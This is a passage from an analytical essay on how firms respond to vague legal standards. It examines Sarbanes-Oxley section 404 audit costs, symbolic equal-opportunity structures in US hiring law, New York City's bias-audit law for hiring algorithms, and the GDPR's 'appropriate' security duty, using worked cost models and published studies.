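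If the limit could fall anywhere from 0 to 40, the chance of liability at a risk level of 20 is still 50%, but an extra unit of risk raises it by only 2.5 points. The margin effect shrinks to 2.5 while the escape effect remains 5. The firm now chooses a risk level of about 21.9, so it takes too much risk. With a range of 10 to 30, the two effects cancel out.

| Where the limit may fall | Risk chosen if liable for all the harm | Risk chosen if liable only for harm above the limit |
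|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 to 25 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 23.7 |
| 0 to 40 | 21.9 | 24.7 |

Even when the limit is right on average, a firm can therefore become more careful if the limit is moderately vague and less careful if it is very vague.

In the last column, the firm pays only for the harm above the limit, which is *L*(*x*) minus the harm a firm exactly at the limit would have caused. Barely exceeding the limit then costs almost nothing, so a safety margin isn't worth having. The margin effect disappears, leaving [1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*), which is never negative. The firm is too careless in all three uncertain cases. In this model, overcompliance requires a penalty that jumps at the limit.

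The size of the penalty also affects how cautious firms are. Economists often recommend dividing penalties by the chance of punishment, which here would mean doubling them. Calfee and Craswell show that this works if firms pay only for harm above the limit. If firms pay for all the harm and the limit lies between 15 and 25, doubling the penalty would make an overcautious firm even more cautious. The firm would choose 20 if it had to pay for two thirds of the harm.

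In the example, these mistakes only slightly reduce the firm's gain minus the harm to others, which is about 198 at either 18.1 or 21.9, compared with 200 at the optimum. But the harm itself is about 82 in the cautious case (18.1) and 120 in the careless one (21.9), so the people living near the railway would care a lot about which mistake the firm made.

Section 404 had the kind of jump that creates a margin effect, because a single material weakness prevented managers from calling their controls effective. An auditor who approved bad controls risked a lawsuit and criticism from the PCAOB's inspectors, while the client paid for any extra testing. Managers and auditors therefore both had good reason to do more than they thought necessary. But no one has measured the range of standards they considered possible, so the model can explain overspending but can't be used to estimate how much there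 was.

The same reasoning applies to other vague duties, including the security duty in Europe's data protection law and Colorado's new rules on automated decisions. Vagueness doesn't produce much caution if firms expect the limit to be lenient. Suppose the staffing company in Denver believes the attorney general's promise to concentrate on egregious violations, and expects the effective limit to be between 30 and 40. In the example, it would take a risk of 30, the highest level at which it is sure to escape liability, and cause harm of 225.

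### Other explanations for the cost

Auditors had reasons to charge more that were unrelated to section 404. Palmrose describes a more conservative climate after the scandals, in which the PCAOB's chairman spoke of "tough love". CFO, a magazine for finance managers, reported that audit fees rose 42% even at companies that did not yet have to comply. *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation*, from the KU School of Business, describes similar findings by Ettredge, Sherwood and Sun. Cosgrove and Niederjohn (2008) suggest in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* that accounting firms may also have been selling cheap audits to attract consulting work. The Act restricted such consulting, so audit prices might have risen even without section 404.

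Section 404 may itself have raised audit fees for organizations exempt from it by keeping auditors busy. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* reports that fees rose 5% at nonprofits whose auditors had taken on section 404 work.

These explanations weaken simple comparisons of fees before and after the law. They affect comparisons around the $75 million threshold less, because companies on both sides were hiring auditors under the same market conditions. In a study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues examined companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Those subject to section 404(b) paid 50% more in audit fees than exempt companies, and their selling and administrative expenses were 25% higher. Fear of liability is also only partly a rival explanation, because in Calfee and Craswell's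 model larger penalties are one reason vague rules lead to excessive care.

Another possibility is that companies were catching up on neglected work. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act had required them to keep adequate controls since 1977, but before 2002 few companies published an assessment of those controls and almost none had an auditor check it. The SEC's staff suggest that companies may have counted overdue repairs to their controls as a cost of section 404. If so, that money paid for controls the older law already required, and companies had underinvested for years under a similar "reasonable assurance" standard, perhaps because they thought checks were unlikely.

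McCallen and colleagues found no early decline in the extra cost among the small companies they studied, although one-off repairs and learning should both have made it fade. The audit premium did shrink in 2009 and 2010, but it returned to roughly its early level from 2011, after regulators had pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly. Repairs and learning can't easily explain that rebound, which suggests that spending depended on the intensity of inspection as well as the wording of the standard. These results don't necessarily contradict the savings in the SEC's survey, which were concentrated among larger companies.

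The most important objection is that the spending may have been worth it. In the SEC's survey, 73% of respondents said section 404 had improved their internal controls and 48% said it had helped them prevent and detect fraud. The data firm Audit Analytics (2007) credited section 404 with reducing material restatements, in which a company must correct accounts it has already published. In FEI's March 2005 survey, 94% of companies said the costs exceeded the benefits, but many of the benefits go to investors rather than to the companies that pay the costs.

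The evidence on whether accounts became more accurate is mixed. McCallen and colleagues found no improvement from section 404(b) among small companies. According to Compliance Week, a 2011 SEC staff study concluded that financial reporting is more reliable when an auditor is involved. But an auditor's approval does not guarantee accurate accounts. Palmrose points out that Enron was one of the few companies that had voluntarily published an auditor-attested report on its controls.

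The best sign of waste comes from 30 interviews that the SEC's staff held with lenders, analysts and other users of company accounts. They generally valued section 404, and most thought its benefits had not changed much over time, even though the average company subject to both parts had just cut its compliance costs by about $540,000. If the dropped work had been important, some of them might have noticed. The group was small, and some of the saving came from doing the same work more efficiently, but the interviews suggest that companies had been paying for at least some testing that did little good. Whether the remaining $2.33 million was worth spending depends on how many frauds and errors it prevented, which these surveys can't measure.

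Lawmakers eventually decided that the auditor's report wasn't worth its cost at small companies. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with public floats below $75 million from this requirement, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. The SEC (2020) later extended the exemption to certain companies with low revenues. Managers at exempt companies must still maintain controls and assess them every year, but no outside auditor has to attest to the assessment.

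## Hiring law, from equal-opportunity offices to algorithm audits

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned American employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Finance managers unsure how to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley could at least borrow the standard meant for their auditors. Employers in the 1960s had no comparable standard, so they had to guess what would count as compliance, and a judge might assess that guess years later if an employee sued.

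*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, used a nationwide survey of 346 organizations to model how formal responses to the law spread among employers. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, whose staff were responsible for fair treatment at work, or grievance procedures, which let employees complain inside the company. Edelman argued that these structures served as visible symbols of compliance. An outsider can easily check that a company has an equal-opportunity office, but can't easily see how the company decides whom to promote.

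Employers are left to define compliance for themselves when a law is ambiguous, regulates their procedures, and is weakly enforced, according to *Organizations and Law* (2024), a Talking About Organizations podcast page on Edelman's work. If one employer's solution survives a legal challenge, or never faces one, other employers tend to copy it.

Grievance procedures spread especially fast. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) found that the number covering nonunion workers grew exponentially between 1964 and 1983, although no law directly required them and no union had demanded them. These employers didn't wait for the law to become clear, as the coal plants did before buying scrubbers. One likely reason is that an office or a written procedure costs far less than a scrubber and is easier to abandon. The Civil Rights Act was also already in force, so an employer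 that waited could be sued.

### How courts came to accept the structures

Managers often knew little about the law and relied on personnel and diversity specialists to explain it. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, describes how these specialists persuaded companies to buy all sorts of measures by exaggerating the legal risk. They claimed, for example, that a grievance procedure would protect a company in court.

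That claim gradually became truer. According to Dobbin, company lawyers kept citing grievance procedures in harassment cases, and judges began to mention them occasionally, then to treat them as relevant but not enough to clear an employer. In 1998, the Supreme Court accepted them in two decisions, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, as part of a defense against claims of a hostile working environment. Dobbin complains that a judge can now ignore widespread harassment, look for a procedure and "check the box". But under the rulings, the employer must also show that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure or avoid the harm, and the defense is unavailable if a supervisor's harassment led to a dismissal or demotion.

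Judges seem to have given such structures a lot of credit. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2018) analyzes a representative sample of federal court opinions and describes judges who infer from the presence of these structures that an employer did not discriminate, without seriously examining them. Court opinions may understate the effect, because dropped cases produce no opinion, and Dobbin reports that employees' lawyers often advise clients to drop a case once the employer points to its diversity program.

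These structures may still have been useful. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, covers 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did little to raise the share of women and Black men in management. The broadest gains came from making particular people responsible for progress, through affirmative action plans, committees or dedicated staff. Training also worked better in workplaces that had done this. Employers chose these measures themselves, so some of the gains may reflect a commitment they already had. Still, the results suggest that an equal-opportunity office can be an effective control if its staff are held responsible for who gets promoted.

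### Cosmetic compliance

American courts reward companies for having a compliance program in other fields besides employment law. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Krawiec pointed to similar rewards in environmental, securities and health care law, and in the sentencing of companies convicted of crimes. Courts are supposed to reward only effective programs, but a company can easily copy the outward signs of one, and a judge looking back after a violation will struggle to tell the difference.

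Suppose the staffing company in Denver expects discrimination suits to cost it $2 million. Thorough testing of its ranking tool would cost $0.8 million and halve both the discrimination and the suits. A complaints procedure would cost $0.2 million and would not change which applicants the tool rejects. But once judges accept the procedure as evidence of good faith, the company can use it to defeat 60% of the suits.

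| What the company buys | Total cost before judges accept the procedure ($ million) | Total cost afterwards ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Testing | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Complaints procedure | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Both | 2.0 | 1.4 |

At first, the company is best off buying the testing. After the judges change their minds, it is best off buying only the procedure, because testing would now save $0.4 million in lawsuits, half of what it costs. The company therefore drops the testing, and twice as many applicants suffer discrimination. Krawiec calls this under-deterrence.

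She also warns of waste. A company that tests its tool out of conviction will also buy the procedure, which prevents no discrimination, because spending $0.2 million on it saves $0.6 million in lawsuits. She cites an estimate that American companies spent $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results. Token compliance can therefore raise total compliance spending while leaving people less protected.

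Krawiec accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. Her argument depends on judges being bad at telling good programs from poor ones, not on managers being cynical. If judges could easily check whether a program worked, companies would have a reason to buy ones that did.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City tried to make employers publish actual results. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless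 some other law requires it.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get an impact ratio. If the tool advances 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so it allows an employer to post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

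The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, this phrase applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a person's judgment.

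Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the software's score, and 30% each on an interview and work experience, needs an audit. One that gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and experience 33% doesn't. Most recruiters probably don't assign exact weights, so the employer decides how to describe what they do, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that description.

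Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so an employer can't easily work out how much it might owe. Job seekers can't sue under this law, and the city relies mainly on complaints to enforce it. But applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists, and even those who know about it can't see how much weight the employer gives it.

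### Silence from most employers

About four months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching company websites and profiles on two job sites. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and their supervising researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Eleven employers had posted both. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

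Only some of the possible explanations for the 95% figure involve employers breaking the law. Some employers may not have used such a tool, or may have used one in a way the law doesn't cover. Others may not have known about the law, or may have been waiting for an auditor. Some may have sent their notices by email, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't submit applications. Others may have posted their audits somewhere hard to find, or paid for an audit and kept it private.

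The researchers call it null compliance when the public can find no evidence that an employer complied and can't tell whether it had to. The term describes what the public knows, not whether the employer in fact complied.

Researchers can count the audits employers post, but they don't know how many employers were required to post one. If the law covered 6% of the 267 employers with New York jobs, about 16 should have posted an audit, and 14 audits would suggest nearly full compliance. If it covered 60%, the same 14 would mean that over nine in ten covered employers were breaking the law. These calculations also assume that only covered employers post audits, but one company introduced its audit with a long explanation of why its tool wasn't covered.

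Surveys of how many companies use AI in hiring can't show how many the law covers, because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. If its old tool was biased, the law may have helped applicants in a way that a count of audits would miss. But the company's human recruiters may also be biased, and the law doesn't require an audit of them.

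### Token compliance and deciding that a rule does not apply

Posting an audit and changing nothing may be token compliance. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover it does even less, and may spend almost nothing beyond the fee for an hour with a lawyer. Whether that decision is evasion depends on what its recruiters do.

Suppose three employers use hiring software. The first uses it to rank applicants but tells recruiters to read every application and treat the ranking as a minor factor, and they do. The law probably doesn't cover this employer, and fewer people may lose a job because of a bad score. The second gives its recruiters the same instruction but also 500 applications a day, so they interview whoever ranks highest. The law covers this employer if the ranking in fact outweighs everything else, whatever its policy says. The third uses software only to schedule interviews.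 None of the three posts anything, and an applicant can't tell them apart.

The second employer is the real concern. Its behavior is closer to underinvestment than to token compliance, although its written policy might become token compliance if the employer shows it to a regulator. In a company's accounts, token compliance appears as spending that buys little safety, while a wrong decision about scope appears as no spending at all. Clearer audit standards would help with token compliance but wouldn't affect an employer that has decided the audit requirement doesn't apply to it.

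*Null Compliance* recommends basing coverage on what the tool does, so that the law would apply to any software that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking. Employers would then have little to interpret. The drawback is that they could no longer avoid the audit by giving the score less weight, which the current rule may encourage some of them to do.

### Why an employer might keep its audit private

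Some employers apparently accepted that the law covered them and paid for an audit, then broke the law by not posting it. Several audit firms told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) that clients had declined to publish an audit of a covered tool. The researchers interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

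Local Law 144 allows low impact ratios, but other laws restrict discrimination, and a published ratio of 0.7 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a case. Federal law does not protect employers from the consequences of publishing. A ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee safety in court either, so a cautious lawyer might advise against posting even a good result.

At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. If the employer thinks the city has a 5% chance of noticing, the expected penalty is about $27,000. If posting a bad audit would raise the chance of a $2 million lawsuit by three percentage points, the expected cost of posting is $60,000, and the employer saves money by breaking the law. At a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be about $110,000, and posting would be cheaper.

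It is unclear how realistic the lawsuit figure is. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists one completed federal case over a hiring algorithm, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which settled for $365,000, less than a year of the city's maximum penalties. The case was also unusual because it didn't depend on comparing selection rates, since the software automatically rejected older applicants. The same list shows suits against the software company Workday and the broadcaster Sirius XM as still open, and a large judgment in either could change employers' calculations. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal outcomes, so for now private plaintiffs are probably the greater threat.

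### Why the posted audits looked favorable

The audits in the Cornell study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. If the auditors are right, the posted audits are not typical.

Selective posting is one obvious explanation. One employer removed its audit before the students began searching, and an archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. But the employer may have removed it because it had stopped using the tool in New York, and it didn't answer the researchers' questions. The pattern is consistent with selective posting but doesn't prove it, since nobody outside these companies has seen the missing audits.

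The rules also allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because small samples give erratic ratios. Employers omitted about 20% of their ratios for this reason. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups, so the public learns least about some of the most disadvantaged applicants.

An employer may pool its data with data from other employers that use the same tool, which can also make the tool look better. Suppose one employer's tool selects 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. Another employer's selects 50% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If equal numbers of each group apply to each employer, the combined rates are 55% and 50%, a ratio of 0.91. The second employer's results don't help the Black applicants whom the first employer turned down.

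*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data, using about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the vendor's algorithms recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% showed a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, even after correction for multiple tests. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

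These results call for some caution because only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, and the records are from before Local Law 144 took effect. The combined figure also covers many models from one vendor, while New York's rules concern employers that share a tool. The study shows that an accurately calculated average can hide a problem, but not how often this happens in posted audits.

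Some of the tools may also have been fair. Vendors know about the four-fifths threshold and have good reason to design for it, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its models. The favorable audits are therefore weak evidence of either fair or unfair hiring in New York. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says that mathematical measures alone can't capture every effect of a biased algorithm, so an audit can report accurate ratios and still omit most of what an applicant would want to know. The paper treats checks on a company's governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous test.

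### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

These were 32 companies that had already posted audits. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took their names from lists by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. These findings can't be used to estimate how many employers that hadn't posted audits broke the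 law. The 17 potential violations also don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies were at fault, since one company can have several.

The complaints system worked badly too. When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. So the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, although the department said it saw no sign of widespread violations.

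This kind of enforcement makes posting an audit less attractive to employers, because the audit gives inspectors something to criticize. An employer that posts nothing is unlikely to hear from them unless someone complains and the complaint reaches the right office. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it.

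The department blamed limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to create a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to investigate every potential violation the auditors had identified. The promised changes should therefore improve checks on employers that post audits more than on those that don't.

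There is little sign so far that enforcement has become much stricter. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described it as quiet in August 2026 but warned that it could tighten quickly. Such warnings warrant slight skepticism because law firms advise employers on compliance and Timko and Schmidt's company sells bias audits. Dobbin makes the same complaint about the diversity specialists of earlier decades. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

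Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for covered decisions, but the state has postponed the rules on how to do so. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices but not bias audits. An employer's duties there will depend partly on how much the tool influences its decisions, as they do in New York.

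Connecticut will also let courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination suits. This gives companies a reason to test, whereas New York's disclosure rule may discourage testing. But it also resembles the way grievance procedures became a defense. In the Denver example, a superficial test could replace the complaints procedure, cost $0.2 million and defeat most of the suits. Whether Connecticut's employers buy thorough tests will depend on how closely judges read the results and whether they ask what the company changed afterwards.

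## Europe's data protection law and its undefined security duty

New York's hiring law specifies which ratios auditors must calculate, but Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies much less guidance on how to protect personal data. The GDPR has applied since May 25, 2018, to organizations in the European Union and to many outside it that serve people there.

Article 32 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". A firm has to weigh the state of the art, the cost of the measures, what it does with the data, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article lists encryption, regular testing and the ability to restore lost data, but requires them only "as appropriate". An approved certificate can help a firm show that it complied, but is not conclusive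 proof.

A firm that discovers a breach of personal data has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The maximum fine for violating this duty or the security duty is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A regulator can also treat bad security as a violation of the law's basic principles, which doubles both limits.

In 2018 a firm had almost no way to find out what security measures would satisfy the law. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its list of security outcomes only in May, the month the law took effect, and the outcomes were goals, such as detecting security events. In *CBI Cyber Security*, a September speech to business leaders, ICO deputy commissioner Dipple-Johnstone (2018) said the office had not yet fined anyone under the new law. Parliament had not yet approved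 the ICO's policy on when to impose fines.

Copying other firms, as American employers did with grievance procedures, wasn't safe either. In *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR*, Selzer, Woods and Böhme (2021) conclude from legal commentaries that a measure can be "state of the art" before it has become established in practice. A firm could therefore adopt the same measures as its competitors and still fall short of Article 32.

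### Breach reports nobody needed

The clearest sign of excessive caution comes from the ICO's telephone line for reporting breaches. In the first three months it received about 500 calls a week, and in roughly a third of those calls the caller decided, after talking to an officer, that the breach didn't need reporting. According to Dipple-Johnstone, some firms wanted to be transparent or manage a perceived risk, and others thought they had to report everything.

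Suppose a staffing company in Dublin emails 40 applicants' details to the wrong client, who promises to delete them. The company is almost sure that it doesn't have to report this. Reporting would cost €500 in staff time, but the company estimates a 2% chance that, if it doesn't report, the regulator will later decide it should have and fine it €50,000. That is an expected cost of €1,000, so the company reports. The 72-hour limit for reporting adds to the pressure because the company may have to decide before it knows what happened.

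These calls were overcompliance, but they cost firms little. A call that ends with "you needn't report this" may be a sensible way to clear up an ambiguity. The ICO also expected the problem to shrink as firms got used to the threshold. The calls are not evidence either way on whether firms were spending too much on preventing breaches.

Some firms instead report too little. According to heise online's *Bitkom Survey*, a quarter of 603 German companies surveyed by Bitkom, a digital industry association, admitted to violating data protection rules in the previous year. Of those, 29% had not reported the violation. Not every violation has to be reported, so some of these firms probably had no duty to do so.

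### Spending compared with fines

In the same survey, 62% of companies said they overdo data protection for fear of violating the GDPR. Bitkom lobbies for looser rules, and its members know that reporting excess would help its case. The figure also covers all data protection work, not just security. Companies named documentation most often as a source of effort (73%), just ahead of technical measures (69%), so some of the excess may be paperwork that doesn't protect anyone.

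Selzer and colleagues tried to measure the excess in euros. In July 2020 they interviewed 27 organizations about the cost of meeting three requirements: sending personal data confidentially by email, training staff and restricting physical access. They also collected 85 fines that cited Article 32 and divided that count by the number of businesses in Europe to estimate how likely a fine was.

| Employees | Yearly cost of measures for data of ordinary risk | Average fine | Expected fine per year | Expected loss at a 25% chance of an incident |
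|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €78,400 | €5,600 | under €0.01 | €2,230 |
| 250 | €211,000 | €77,000 | under €1 | €20,000 |
| 5,000 | €1.31 million | €9 million | about €7,500 | €2.25 million |

Most organizations seemed to be spending far too much relative to the fines they could expect. The last column replaces the tiny chance of a fine with the much larger chance that something goes wrong, and adds a small amount for compensation. The researchers found that small organizations still appeared to overspend by this measure, while large ones were roughly in balance.

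Both findings depend on a few entries in the data. Of the small company's €78,400, some €73,800 pays for gate staff to register visitors, and few companies with ten employees would hire such staff. Without them, the yearly cost is €4,600. The average fine for large companies depends on two British fines, recorded at about €315 million in total. Those were the amounts the ICO proposed in 2019 for British Airways and the hotel group Marriott. In October 2020, after the researchers had collected their data, the ICO cut them to £20 million and £18.4 million. With the final amounts, the average fine falls to about €2 million and the expected loss to about €0.5 million, so the large companies no longer look balanced.

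Even with better numbers, this method couldn't establish defensive overinvestment, because fines don't measure harm. Selzer and colleagues found no court award for a violation of Article 32 alone, and the person suing got nothing in eight of 13 other GDPR cases, but people whose data leaks can still lose money or suffer anxiety. The researchers also acknowledge that the fined firms had at least some protection in place. A firm with none would presumably face many more incidents, which the spending is meant to prevent.

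Security measures also have commercial benefits unrelated to the law. Nine of the 27 organizations said they needed the measures to win customers, and seven said the measures had improved their business. These benefits may explain why all 27 bought some protection even though the expected fine was close to zero.

Few organizations had calculated what a breach would cost them. Sixteen had never considered it, and two large organizations had looked only at the maximum fine, which for one of them was €250 million. Among the others that gave figures, large organizations guessed well below the averages in the table, and the rest guessed close to them. A company that budgets for the maximum fine will buy a much bigger safety margin than one that budgets for the average, so fear of the maximum could well have led a few big firms to overspend.

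### Leaving Europe

Some firms avoided the question by withdrawing. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers on the day the law took effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimates that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones.

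That estimate relies heavily on timing. Neither it nor the newspapers' decision shows whether a firm found the rules too expensive or couldn't work out what they were.

### Consent banners

The best evidence of token compliance comes from the law's consent rules rather than its security duty. Websites that track visitors usually need their consent, and many buy a ready-made banner from a specialist vendor to collect it. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 banners from the five most popular vendors on the 10,000 leading websites in the UK. Of these, 11.8% required active consent, made rejecting everything as easy as accepting it, and had no boxes ticked in advance.

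These are minimum conditions, so the true share of lawful banners may have been even lower. The sites had spent money on a visible symbol of compliance, much as American employers had with their equal-opportunity offices. But vagueness in the law doesn't explain this well, because the GDPR's preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes and the EU's highest court had confirmed this in October 2019, months before the study came out.

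A better explanation is that illegal banners were profitable and regulators rarely objected. In an experiment with 40 people by the same researchers, removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and more consent means more advertising revenue. A clearer rule would have changed little for website owners who already knew the rule and expected no penalty.

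### Firms that did very little

Many firms had hardly begun to prepare. In a British government survey published in January 2018, four months before the deadline, 38% of businesses had heard of the GDPR. Of those, 27% had made changes because of it, and 49% of that group had changed their cybersecurity. This means that about 5% of all businesses had changed their cybersecurity because of the GDPR. Some of the rest may already have had adequate security, but uncertainty about the word "appropriate" can't explain inaction by firms that had never heard of the law.

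The ICO's investigations also found neglect. Dipple-Johnstone listed deferred security investment, lapsed training, boards unaware of the risk, and misconfigured systems open to long-known attacks. These examples came from cases that ended in fines, so they describe the worst firms. One organization interviewed by Selzer and colleagues had at least 100 breaches before it hired an outside data protection officer and realized it needed to act.

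### Small firms and strict regulators

Small firms pay more per employee for the same protection. Excluding the gate staff in the table, protecting ordinary-risk data costs the ten-person company about €460 per employee each year and the 5,000-person company about €190. Training a data protection officer costs a similar amount whether the officer serves ten colleagues or thousands. Small firms also have the weakest legal reason to spend, because they are much less likely to be fined. Large companies made up 62.5% of the fined organizations but only a tiny fraction of European businesses.

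Profits followed a similar pattern. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which firms heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT providers had no significant decline. Lower profits could come from good security spending, wasted spending or lost advertising income, so they can't be used to judge whether anyone's data became safer.

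Less is known about strict and lenient national regulators. In the heise online report, 54% of German companies complained that interpretation varies within the EU, and 37% that it varies within Germany. These figures record complaints rather than measured differences, and a strict regulator may also explain itself well.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors just after the law took effect, and were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. By the end of 2018, vendor use had recovered overall, remaining lower only among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinized most. This is some indirect evidence that firms may have taken precautions when they didn't know how strictly the law would be enforced, then relaxed them once they saw where enforcement was concentrated.

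### The law's cost and its vagueness

Most of these studies compare firms before and after May 2018, when many things changed at once, so they can't easily separate the effects of the law's ambiguity from those of its requirements. A clear law with the same requirements would also have cost money, pushed out marginal apps and burdened small firms. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that a shift from radical to incremental innovation may partly reflect uncertainty about how to comply, which leaves open how much uncertainty contributed. The German companies cited both problems, with 82% unsure exactly what the GDPR required and 69% thinking it required too much.

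The EU's 1995 data protection directive had already used the same vague wording, requiring "appropriate" technical and organizational measures, and British law had repeated the phrase. The big changes in 2018 were higher penalties and more publicity. Britain had previously capped penalties at £500,000. If firms suddenly became more careful about security, the old wording alone can't have been the reason. But it may have mattered more once a wrong guess about what it required could cost millions, as the model of uncertain standards in the discussion of Sarbanes-Oxley would predict.

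Calls to the ICO's telephone line come closest to isolating the effect of vagueness. The reporting threshold and the maximum fine were the same before and after each call, and only the caller's understanding changed, yet a third of callers dropped their report. The firms that called were probably the most doubtful, so this share can't be applied to all firms. Nobody has run an equivalent test on security budgets.

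### Whether "appropriate" became clearer

Later decisions narrowed the duty somewhat. When the ICO fined British Airways, it named measures the airline should have taken, including limits on access, simulated attacks and multi-factor authentication. A large company that lacks these today would struggle to argue that its security is appropriate.

In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organization has to show that its measures were appropriate, and a judge must examine them. The court also accepted that fear of data misuse can count as damage, which exposes firms to the kind of claim that had mostly failed when Selzer and colleagues counted them. Firms now have a better idea of how a court will reason and a stronger incentive to document their choices,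 but they still have no list of sufficient controls. In its guidance, the ICO still asks for "appropriate steps" to assess security risks.

It is hard to say whether spending followed. The interviews with 27 organizations took place before the final British Airways fine and were never repeated. In Bitkom's survey, 69% of companies said their data protection effort had grown in the past year, which doesn't suggest that experience has made compliance easier. But that figure covers the whole law, and the extra effort could have gone into better security or more paperwork.

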